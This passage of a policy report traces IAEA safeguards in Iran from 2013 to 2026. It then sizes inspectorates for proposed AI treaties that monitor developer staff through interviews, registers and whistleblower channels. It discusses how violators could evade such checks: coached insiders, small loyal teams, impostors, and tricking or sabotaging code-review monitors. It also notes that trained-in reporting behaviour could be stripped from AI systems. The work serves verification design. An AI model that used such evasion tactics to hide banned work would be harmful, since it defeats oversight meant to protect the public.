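Iran's share of all PDI rose from 11% in 2013 to 28% in 2015, while the agency's total workload grew by a few percent a year. An inspectorate that hires only for average growth cannot train new inspectors in time for a rise this fast, so it will have to take experienced people from other work.

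### The cuts from 2021

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran later began to exceed the deal's limits, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. The IAEA has not carried out complementary access there since. Iran also stopped sending early design information about new plants, which the agency says Iran had no right to do.

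In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium, but they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Even if the cameras were restored, the agency would have to reconstruct the missing years from Iran's own production records, and it could not be sure that the records were complete.

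Meanwhile Iran enriched uranium up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of this material, or more than ten SQs, by 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg.

### Withdrawal and partial return

On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to see it, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and, by the end of the month, had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the new plant is.

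On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that by 12 November inspectors had visited Bushehr and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, and a team was on its way to others at Isfahan. Iran counted 11 inspections since late August, about an eighth of the 2019 rate. None was at a bombed site, and Iran had not sent the required report on what had happened to the nuclear material at the bombed sites.

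On 20 November the board passed a resolution asking Grossi for regular reports that included the location and size of Iran's uranium stock. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Its foreign minister said the resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

### From the attacks of 2026 to November

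In early February 2026 the IAEA noticed in satellite images regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped all fieldwork in the country until it visited Bushehr on 1–3 June.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, states that the agency was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at Iran's declared facilities other than Bushehr. The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped. It assessed that the attacks of June 2025 had left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities untouched.

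Later that month Grossi said that a memorandum between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors. Iran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In October Grossi asked for immediate access at the UN Security Council. On 19 November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. Inspectors should check the highly enriched uranium every month, but by then they had not verified it for 17 months.

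### The reasons each side gives

Iran says it cannot carry out normal safeguards while it is under attack or threat of attack. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the situation made them "legally untenable and materially impracticable". According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), in November it cited the US president's threats against its nuclear facilities but said it was firmly committed to resuming its obligations when conditions allowed. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported its ambassador's argument that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect.

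The IAEA agrees that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and Grossi has repeatedly said nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. But the agency says Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. It has offered to return gradually. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board in November that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

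Iran's security concern is credible. A report on where its uranium is and which machines still work would be very useful to anyone planning another attack, even if the IAEA tried to keep it confidential. But that concern is a much weaker reason for keeping inspectors out of small research reactors that nobody has bombed, some of which they visited in autumn 2025. It also can't explain why Iran cut inspectors' access in 2021, more than four years before the first of these attacks.

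### Inspectors without access

More staff would not have solved any of this. The IAEA says it is ready to return at short notice, but its inspectors would still be waiting for Iran's permission even if members paid all their overdue dues. In August 2025 the IAEA (2025) still estimated the yearly cost of verifying the 2015 deal and Iran's additional protocol at €10.4 million, although Iran had stopped applying both in 2021.

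The agency can send some of the waiting inspectors to other countries, but it may need them back quickly. Restarting inspections would also take more work than continuing them would have. Inspectors would have to find and remeasure nearly 10 tonnes of enriched uranium, some of it possibly under rubble, instead of checking seals on containers they had already measured. An inspectorate that loses access therefore has too little work for its staff at first and may later have too much.

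### Requests to interview scientists

The IAEA came closest to monitoring people when it investigated whether Iran had once worked on a bomb. Inspectors routinely talk to plant operators, but neither a comprehensive agreement nor the additional protocol gives them a general right to interview a particular scientist. In February 2006 the board asked Iran for access to individuals, acknowledging that this went beyond Iran's formal obligations.

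Iran allowed very few such interviews. The IAEA tried for years to meet Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom it identified as the head of Iran's earlier weapons-related work, but Iran never agreed, and he was assassinated in November 2020. The agency publishes a yearly count of its inspections but not of its interviews, so it is hard to say exactly how rare the interviews were.

A government with something to hide has reason to refuse interviews, since a scientist can reveal plans that samples and seals can't. But the scientists may also be in danger. Assassins have killed several Iranian nuclear scientists since 2010, including Fakhrizadeh, and Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of exposing their names. In November 2026 Iran also complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Such a reward could easily bring a scientist who speaks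 to inspectors in private under suspicion at home. Proposals for interviewing AI staff would need to include the right to interview in the agreement itself and protect the people interviewed.

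## Proposals to monitor the people who build AI, and how many they would cover

No international inspectorate monitors AI developers, and no treaty gives anyone the right to interview their staff. Some proposals include people-based monitoring, which means checking compliance with an AI agreement by registering the people who do the work, interviewing them, or protecting those who report violations.

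Most proposals rely more on monitoring chips than on monitoring people. Developers may need 10,000 or more specialised AI chips to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. Research is easier to hide because it can require far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two well-known models came from experiments on fewer than eight high-end chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A secret project would eventually need more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, but an agreement that restricts research still has to rely partly on monitoring people.

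### What the proposals include

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks on computing that uses thousands of chips for months. Three layers use devices in or near the chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list verification methods and estimate how soon states could use each one.

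The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest. It would have the United States and China lead a ban on large training runs and on research towards AI far smarter than people. The catalogue and the draft both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, whose researchers argue that such AI could wipe out humanity.

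| Proposal | Whom it would cover | What inspectors could ask | Protection for those who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | Employees who would know if a declaration was false, including some at suppliers | Questions within a narrow scope that both sides have agreed | Routine visits that hide who reported, and possibly rewards and asylum |
| Catalogue | People working on AI development | Questions about compliance with the treaty | Asylum, and channels that work under heavy surveillance |
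| Draft agreement | People who have done restricted research or work in related fields | Questions about their activities, with no agreed list | Asylum, a ban on retaliation, and no enforcement of secrecy contracts |

The six-layer scheme explains in most detail how an employee could report a violation safely. If only informants visited the inspectors, the employer would know who they were. Developers would therefore send relevant staff regularly to a building that the inspectors control, and every visit would last equally long. A visit could work like this:

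1. The developer loads its declaration onto a computer, which its own representative watches to prevent copying.
2. The employee reads the part about their own work. A representative of each side is in the room, but neither can see the screen.
3. The inspector takes a short code calculated from the file, which shows whether the developer has made the same declaration elsewhere.
4. In private, the employee tells the inspector whether the declaration matches what they know.

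An employee can help inspectors without knowing about a secret project. For example, an employee who tells inspectors that their team used half as many chips as the developer declared gives them a reason to look further.

The proposals differ on who else may attend the interviews. Scher and Thiergart want interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could oversee them to prevent misconduct. That oversight would protect researchers from pressure to reveal trade secrets. But hardly anyone would accuse their own government while one of its officials was listening, so the interviews would be better at exposing a company that was deceiving its government than at exposing a secret state project.

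The draft agreement would also create a register of where researchers work. Its precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Researchers would probably object less to the register if it came with a salary, especially since the agreement would put some of them out of work.

If inspectors suspected a site, they could ask for a challenge inspection. The country would have to admit them within 24 hours of a decision by the agreement's executive council, and could receive at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so as drafted, each could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

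Scher's newer proposal lists 28 mechanisms, including full-time auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the resident inspectors that the US nuclear regulator has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies might also have to submit regular statements that nobody is doing banned research, signed by at least five employees from different divisions. Scher ranks whistleblowers first and interviews fourth among eight ways to find secret projects. For companies that have declared themselves, Scher prefers software that reviews their code and the work their AI systems do.

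Scher's proposal for rewarding whistleblowers follows the example of the US financial regulator, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI inspectorate could not easily copy this, because it would have no fines to share if the violator were a government. Its members would have to agree to finance a separate fund.

### The weaknesses their authors admit

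Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective interviews and whistleblower programmes would be. A government could give the forbidden work to a small group of loyal, closely watched people and hide it from everyone else. It could also give inspectors an incomplete staff list or send impostors to the interviews. To detect this, inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, and test whether people know what their jobs require.

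Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, whereas many of the technical methods need several years of development. That is an advantage if governments want an agreement soon. But they assume strong political will, and setting up an interview programme is much easier than using it to catch a state determined to cheat.

The draft agreement concedes that a small group using ordinary hardware might escape notice. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that tracking researchers would work less well if they moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Scher also warns that governments could use some of the mechanisms for political repression. This is a serious objection to a register of researchers, which a government could use against critics as easily as against people breaking the agreement.

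The proposals contain much less detail about the inspectors. The six-layer scheme includes a count of the people who contributed to several models, and the draft agreement includes an estimate of the size of the workforce, but neither gives the number of interviewers it would need. The catalogue's entries on interviews and whistleblowers give no staffing figure either. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) comes closest, with a rough calculation that direct inspection costs would be similar to those of nuclear safeguards or lower. But that calculation is for inspecting chips in data centres, which is different work from interviewing people.

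### How many people could train a frontier model

AI developers employ salespeople, lawyers and many others who could not train a model, so their total headcounts are a poor guide to how many people would be monitored. The lists of contributors that some developers publish with their models are more useful. Scher and colleagues counted the names on six of these lists.

| Developer and model | People listed |
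|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 559 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 470 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 177 |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

The three American lists contain 2,164 names and the three Chinese lists contain 544. Anthropic and xAI had not published enough for a count, and other companies may also have the necessary talent, so Scher and colleagues estimate that the top developers had about 5,000 technical staff in 2025.

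These lists are credits, and developers differ in whom they include. Baker and colleagues counted 529 contributors to Llama 3, while the figure in the draft agreement is 559. They also counted "core contributors" where developers identified them. Core contributors made up 49% of the names for GPT-4, Llama 3 and the first Gemini combined, but the share ranged from 30% to 57% across the three models.

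Even a core contributor may know only one part of the process. David Luan, who led an AI research lab at Amazon, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with an enormous computing budget. The draft agreement puts the number of people critical to frontier development in the hundreds.

The lists don't give a reliable growth rate for updating these figures to 2026. OpenAI's grew from 287 names for GPT-4 to 470 for GPT-5, or about 23% a year, while Google's shrank from 1,254 for the first Gemini to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. A reasonable range for technical staff at the leading developers in late 2026 is 5,000 to 15,000. The total would be about 5,000 if it has not grown since 2025, and about 15,000 if it has doubled and developers missing from the earlier estimate add half as many again.

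| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People who could lead the training of a frontier model | 150 to 1,000 |
| Technical staff at the leading developers | 5,000 to 15,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 900,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions |

The first row's range runs from Luan's figure to the highest number "hundreds" could mean. The last three rows are the draft agreement's estimates. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter to frontier development overall. That seems right for a ban on research, which would also have to cover universities and smaller companies. For a rule that covers only the largest training runs, 5,000 to 15,000 is more realistic.

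The number of people covered also depends on the measure. Extending legal protection for whistleblowers to one more person takes little extra work, so an agreement could protect everyone in the industry, but each interview takes an inspector's time. Baker and colleagues consider regular visits by every employee impractical at the largest suppliers, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, which employ about 100,000 people each. An agreement might therefore protect a million people, register tens of thousands and regularly interview only a few thousand.

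The people most worth interviewing may work outside AI research. If a state built a secret data centre, construction workers, chip suppliers and finance staff might notice before anyone at a known developer did. To tamper with monitoring devices, the state would probably need hardware security specialists. One academic told Baker and colleagues that there were 100 to 200 of these specialists in the United States, counting graduate students, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. Inspectors could plausibly get to know most of a group that small.

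A register would grow even if the industry didn't, because the draft agreement also covers people who used to do restricted research. If developers employ 10,000 technical staff and replace 10% of them every year, and nobody who leaves comes back, the register would list 15,000 people after five years. A ban might stop developers from hiring for the forbidden work, but the people who already know how to do it would still need monitoring.

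### Cheaper training brings in more organisations

Better methods and data keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. If an agreement prohibits models above a certain capability, more organisations will therefore have enough computing power to break it every year. If it instead sets a fixed limit on computing power, the models that people can legally train keep getting more capable, and governments have to lower the limit to maintain the same level of safety.

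In February 2026, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, gave a best guess that the computing power needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with anything from twofold to fiftyfold plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older estimate of twofold to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. It looked at the models that had reached each level of capability with the least computing power so far, and averaged the trends using subjective weights.

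The estimates vary this much because few models have reliable figures for both computing power and capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold when it compared individual models, but the results ranged from twofold to four-hundredfold, and it called the method "quite unreliable". The tenfold figure is reasonable for planning, but an inspectorate should not rely on it.

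The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations but let people keep clusters of up to 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. A cluster of that size would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model fell a hundredfold, the same unmonitored cluster could train one in a week.

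| Yearly fall in computing needs | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

Small organisations may benefit less than the table suggests. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and both help more as training runs get larger. In the paper's experiments, as summarised by Epoch AI, a newer model design cut computing needs 6-fold in very small training runs but 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. But organisations that are behind can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In one early case, this preserved 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its computing.

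Progress can also come in jumps. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs sevenfold, equal to about two years of average progress. After a similar jump, an inspectorate that had planned for steady growth might have to cover many more organisations at short notice.

An effective agreement would restrict research that reduces the computing needed to train AI models. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If so, computing needs would fall much more slowly, and the number of people covered would also grow slowly. If the restrictions failed, inspectors would have more people to monitor each year, which would make the restrictions even harder to enforce.

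As training gets cheaper, the number of organisations to monitor grows faster than the number of people, since most of the newcomers are small. Suppose ten developers with 500 technical staff each can reach the prohibited capability, and a year later another 40 organisations with 50 each can reach it too. The number of organisations has grown fivefold, but the number of staff has grown by only 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000. Inspectors would need five times as many auditors to place one in every organisation, but only 40% more interviews to cover a fixed share of the staff, plus the extra travel.

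Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and modify the models. Scher suggests that the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Barnett points out that a model that takes at least 10,000 chips to train can run on a few. Unless an agreement stopped developers from publishing weights, a dangerous capability could spread within months from one company to anyone with a few chips. Monitoring the people who train frontier models would then no longer cover most of the people who could misuse that capability.

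### Fewer people may need to know

Cheaper training increases the number of people to monitor, but automation may reduce the number that any one project needs. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does part of the research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex added very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in spring 2025 to about 8% a year later. This suggests that each person can do more, but teams may not have shrunk, because companies may use the extra capacity to take on more work.

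Smaller teams matter because people-based monitoring depends on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. If each member has an independent chance q of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one of n members does so is:

chance of a report = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person has a 1% chance of reporting (q), a project of 300 people has a 95% chance of producing at least one report. With 30 people the chance is 26%, and with 10 it is about 10%. A violator would also pick the most loyal people for a small team, which would lower q. These figures assume that each person decides independently. In reality, one person's doubts may encourage a colleague, or a purge may frighten everyone, but a smaller team would still be easier to keep quiet.

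The workforce can grow at the same time. Suppose a developer with 1,000 technical staff runs four projects of 250 people, and a few years later has 2,000 staff on 40 projects of 50. Inspectors would have twice as many people to cover, while a violation would involve only a fifth as many. Sampling would become less effective, because most interviews would be with people who knew nothing about the violation.

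Barnett thinks the present scarcity of top researchers helps inspectors, since a government could hardly recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. That advantage disappears if AI can do the researchers' work. Scher notes that a secret project now usually needs both experts and chips, but would then need only chips. AI systems are also easy to copy and harder to find than people. But inspectors could monitor them closely without raising the same legal and moral objections as monitoring people would.

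Baker and colleagues suggest training AI engineering systems to report violations and refuse to help with them. A violator could remove this behaviour or never add it, but would need someone to do that work, who could then report it.

Even a fully automated project would probably need people to decide to break the agreement, build the data centre and keep it running. Electricians and maintenance staff may become some of the best people to interview if automation replaces most of the researchers. They might not understand what the chips were computing, but they would know that a data centre existed and roughly how much power it used.

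## How many inspectors would a growing AI workforce need?

An AI inspectorate could decide how many workers to interview using the rule that the IAEA uses to decide how many cans of plutonium to measure. The covered workforce corresponds to the full store of cans, and the people who know of a violation correspond to the cans that have been emptied. The main difference is that an instrument nearly always detects an empty can, whereas someone who knows of a violation may not reveal it in an interview.

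### The sampling rule applied to people

Suppose an agreement covers N workers, and k of them are insiders who know of a violation. Inspectors interview n workers at random, and each interview with an insider has a chance q of revealing the violation.

1. Each insider has a chance of n/N of getting an interview.
2. The chance that a particular insider gets an interview and reveals the violation is therefore qn/N.
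3. The violation stays secret only if this happens with none of the k insiders.

This gives:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − qn/N)^k

Nobody knows the value of q, and the formula also assumes that the outcomes of different insiders' interviews are independent. The table sets q to 1, meaning that every insider interviewed reveals the violation, so it shows the fewest interviews that could give a 90% chance of detection.

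| Covered workers (N) | Insiders (k) | Interviews needed (n) | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 226 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 1,029 | 31 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 230 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 2,251 | 68 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 10,284 | 309 |

The last column assumes that an interview takes three inspector-days and that an inspector can spend 100 days a year on interviews. For example, two inspectors might each spend half a day with the employee, with another two inspector-days going to preparation, travel and checking the answers.

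The number of interviews inspectors need depends almost entirely on the share of workers who know about a violation. If one worker in a hundred knows, about 230 interviews are enough for a workforce of any size. Opinion pollsters can likewise keep the same sample size as a population grows, but nuclear inspectors can't. The share who know can fall as the industry grows, though, because a violation doesn't need more people than before, and automation could let it involve fewer. If the workforce grows from 5,000 to 50,000 while the number of insiders falls from 50 to 10, inspectors need about 45 times as many interviews.

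An inspectorate that still had seven inspectors could carry out 233 interviews a year. Its chance of detecting the violation would have fallen from 90% to about 5%, although its annual report would show as many interviews as before.

The staffing figures are probably too low even if q is 1. IAEA inspectors average about 50 days a year in the field, and at that rate the first case would take 14 inspectors and the last 618. The IAEA's safeguards department has about three people for every inspector, so even 309 inspectors would imply a staff of about 960. The 90% applies to one round of interviews a year, but if a developer could finish a banned training run in three months, inspectors would need to do a full round every quarter, which would take four times the staff.

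### What interviews are likely to reveal

The evidence on q is thin. Baker and colleagues think that employees who agree to lie may struggle to do so convincingly.

Polygraphs would not help much. According to Scher, all CIA and National Security Agency staff have to take them, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two while spying for Moscow. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of them would also wrongly flag about 1,600 others. Scher suggests research into better lie detection, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the technology.

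Americans with security clearances provide some indirect evidence, because they must report events such as their own arrests. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* shows that automated record checks still find useful information that nobody had reported. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a recruitment blog, puts the rate at about 1.13 new alerts per quarter per hundred people enrolled. So some people don't report events even when they could lose their jobs for it. That doesn't give a value for q, since someone who leaves an arrest off a form might still admit it in an interview.

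If q is low, hiring more inspectors can raise the chance of detection only so far. Suppose only one insider in ten would give the violation away. With 10 insiders, interviewing the entire workforce would give a 65% chance of detection, whether that workforce is 5,000 or 50,000. For interviewing everyone once to reach 90%, the violation would have to involve at least 22 insiders. With 50 insiders among 5,000 workers, reaching 90% would take 2,251 interviews and 68 inspectors, compared with 226 interviews and seven inspectors if every insider would give the violation away.

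Coaching would make matters worse because the interview results would no longer be independent. Suppose an employer prepares all 50 insiders with the same story, which has a 50% chance of holding up in every interview and a 50% chance of failing in every one. On average q is 0.5. If the results were independent, 226 interviews would give a 68% chance of detection, and interviewing everyone would make detection almost certain. With the shared story, 226 interviews give a 45% chance, and interviewing everyone gives 50%.

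Inspectors would also have to follow up false leads. In the case with 226 interviews, they would meet only about two insiders, and wrongly suspecting 5% of the others would produce 11 false leads. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification of an ambiguous finding, then, if necessary, interviewing more people connected to the suspicion. If inspectors instead answered each false lead by interviewing a whole team of 100 people, the 11 teams would take 3,300 inspector-days, or 33 more inspectors.

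### How long a one-off saving lasts

An inspectorate that spends 20% less effort on each AI worker can cover 25% more of them with the same staff, because 1/0.8 is 1.25. The faster the AI workforce grows, the sooner it will outgrow that extra capacity.

| Reduction in effort per worker | Growth of 3% a year | Growth of 23% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5 years | 1.1 years | 4 months |
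| 50% | 23 years | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| 98% | 132 years | 19 years | 5.6 years |

The middle column uses the growth rate of OpenAI's published lists of contributors. The last row uses the reduction that the EU's research service reported for its tool for reviewing surveillance images, which was by far the largest saving in any of the nuclear cases. Even if inspectors could match that saving for interviews, a workforce that doubled every year would cancel it out in less than six years.

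These figures assume that inspection effort grows only as fast as the workforce. If the number of workers doubled every year while the number of insiders halved, inspectors would need roughly four times as many interviews as the year before, and that growth would cancel a 20% saving in about two months.

A budget that grows with the industry would do more than any single saving. Baker points out that if a violation takes a fixed number of AI chips, inspectors have to examine twice as many when the world's stock doubles. Baker argues that this would remain affordable because once chip production is very high, it could double only if the world economy also grew a great deal. Similarly, a fee for each covered worker would raise ten times as much money from a workforce ten times as large. That would pay for 70 inspectors instead of seven, which would be enough if a violation still involved 50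 people. If that number fell to 10, the fee would not pay for the other 239 inspectors needed.

### What each nuclear method would need

Random selection is the easiest method to transfer, but it needs a complete and current list of staff, including contractors. As at fuel plants, declarations should come before the draw, and employees could make theirs by filing a short statement of their work. People who resigned would have to remain available for interviews for a few months, as plants had to hold fuel for an agreed time. Otherwise a developer could remove an insider from the list whenever a round was due.

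Inspectors can also divide the workforce into groups, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Baker and colleagues point out that the people who manage a computing cluster may notice if someone uses it for undeclared work. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 workers manage the cluster, and at least four of them would have to know about any undeclared work. If q is 1, inspectors need 876 interviews in that group for a 90% chance of detection, which takes 27 inspectors instead of 309. The saving disappears if the violator needs only one accomplice in the group, or can get the work done by people outside it.

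Inspectors could use lighter checks for developers with a good record only if they had a second chance to notice a violation, as the IAEA has when a state must reprocess diverted reactor fuel. A developer planning a large banned training run would need thousands of chips, so inspectors could interview its staff less often if they monitored chips well. They could not cut back on interviews meant to detect banned research that needs only eight chips.

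A good record also takes time to establish. The IAEA has usually needed four to ten years to reach the broader conclusion about a state, and Anthropic, for example, was founded only in 2021. A developer's record may be a poor guide to its behavior after a takeover or a change of leadership, so the lighter schedule would need to lapse when either happened.

The US Defense Department has considered something similar for the companies that do classified work for it. According to *DOD Has Known About the DCSA Workforce Gap for Years*, an account of a GAO report, its security agency completed only about a third of the required reviews of these companies in the 2023 financial year. Because the agency was short of staff, officials were considering reviewing some sites less often, particularly those that hold no classified material. This may be sensible, but a staff shortage is a poor reason to conclude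 that a site is low-risk.

To fit a plan to each country, inspectors would have to list the ways that country could break the agreement and who would know about each. Baker and colleagues have already done part of this. Their list includes the officials who order or coordinate a violation under every type, whether it is a false declaration, the secret use of a known cluster or a hidden data centre. The IAEA gives priority to steps that several paths share, so these officials would rank high, although they are also the people least likely to talk.

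Inspection plans fitted to each country may be politically harder for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA introduced them mainly in states it already trusted, while an AI agreement would probably start with the United States and China. Each would compare its number of interviews with the other's, and neither would readily accept more because of an analysis it could not read. Equal numbers of interviews would waste some effort but might be the only terms both would sign.

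Exempting small developers would remove a larger share of organisations than of staff. If ten developers had 500 technical staff each and another 40 had 50 each, exempting the smaller ones would remove 80% of the organisations and 29% of the staff. A company of 50 could easily hide a ten-person project, though, so the limit should apply to computing power instead of headcount. Because a company can rent chips within days, cloud providers would have to report any exempt customer that exceeded the limit. Inspectors would also have to add up the computing power of companies with the same owner. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar exemption from some data-storage rules for customers with small amounts of data, with identity checks on a sample to confirm that they are small.

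The nearest equivalent of seals and cameras is software that monitors what employees do on their work devices. Scher notes that companies and governments already use such software widely, but outside inspectors don't oversee it. The code-review software that Scher prefers could report only signs of banned research, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to confirm that the review covered all the code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the software.

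Even accurate software would leave work for people. If 10,000 staff each made ten code changes per working day, they would make about 22 million changes a year. If the software flagged one in 10,000, people would have 2,200 cases to review, which at half a day per case would occupy 11 inspectors. The number of changes may grow much faster than the number of staff now that AI writes most of the code at the leading developers. The software also can't monitor an employee who works on a private laptop.

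Partner regulators could provide some of the interviewers. If a national official replaced one of the two inspectors in the room, each interview would take the inspectorate 2.5 days of work instead of three, and the largest case would need 258 inspectors instead of 309. Sharing the preparation as well could reduce that to about 155. Employees might be less afraid to accuse their own government if the partner were the kind of national verification office that Baker and colleagues describe, which hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. This would help only if the interviewers' careers did not depend on the host government.

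The IAEA can remeasure some of the cans its partner has measured. Repeating an interview is a weaker check, because the employee remembers the first one and has had time to prepare. The inspectorate would do better to choose the employees itself and attend the first interview.

### How people differ from nuclear material

Staff lists go out of date as people change jobs and cross borders, but people who have left an employer have less to lose by talking to inspectors. Suppose 10% of a workforce of 5,000 leaves every year. Interviewing all 500 leavers takes 15 inspectors, as does interviewing 500 current staff at random. Suppose also that there are 50 insiders, who leave as often as anyone else. If q, the chance that interviewing an insider exposes the violation, is 0.1 for everyone, both approaches give a 39% chance of detection. If q is 0.3 for leavers, interviewing them gives a 78% chance.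 A violator would try to keep insiders from resigning, so inspectors should not rely on leavers alone.

Employees who have been interviewed can also tell the rest what to expect, whereas an operator learns nothing from the cans that inspectors have already measured. Inspectors could vary the questions or interview everyone in the sample within a few days, but the second option needs far more people at once. If two inspectors together can hold ten interviews a week, completing 226 in one week takes 46 interviewers, although the yearly workload would keep only seven busy. The inspectorate would have to borrow staff for the busy weeks, as ABACC does for its inspections.

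Workers have a right to privacy and, in many countries, a right not to incriminate themselves. If they could refuse an interview without consequence, insiders would refuse and q would be close to zero. But inspectors who treated every refusal as a sign of guilt would punish people who were merely frightened or wanted a lawyer. A reasonable compromise is for a refusal to lead to closer checks on the employer but no penalty for the employee. The interviews themselves have a precedent in international law, since the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Scher points out, explicitly lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit.

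The most useful difference is that people can volunteer information. In a 2005 report on monitoring nuclear weapons, the US National Academies concluded that the surest way to find a secret store of weapons or material was through human sources, such as someone who leaked what they knew. A confidential reporting channel is open to the whole workforce, so its cost depends mostly on how many tips arrive.

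If each of 10 insiders has a 5% chance of coming forward, the inspectorate has a 40% chance of hearing about the violation without interviewing anyone. If q, the chance that interviewing an insider reveals the violation, is 0.1, also interviewing half of a 50,000-person workforce would raise this to 64% but take 750 inspectors. An inspectorate with a small budget should therefore set up safe reporting channels before it tries to interview a large share of the workforce.

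The evidence that people volunteer information is better than the evidence that they reveal it in interviews. Baker and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers' tips contributed to about $2 billion or more in penalties from the US financial regulator in 2023. But most of those whistleblowers were reporting companies to their own government, which is much safer than reporting their own government to foreigners.

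Scher and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may have another motive to report violations, because some of those involved may fear what they are building. They also mention paying whistleblowers, but acknowledge that this could look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Rewards could also attract false accusations, and Baker and colleagues would pay only after inspectors had independently confirmed the claim.

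### Lessons from US security clearances

The US government already monitors a workforce of millions. It investigates people before they get access to secrets and continues to check on them afterwards. The main investigating agency conducts about 2 million background investigations a year, according to GAO.

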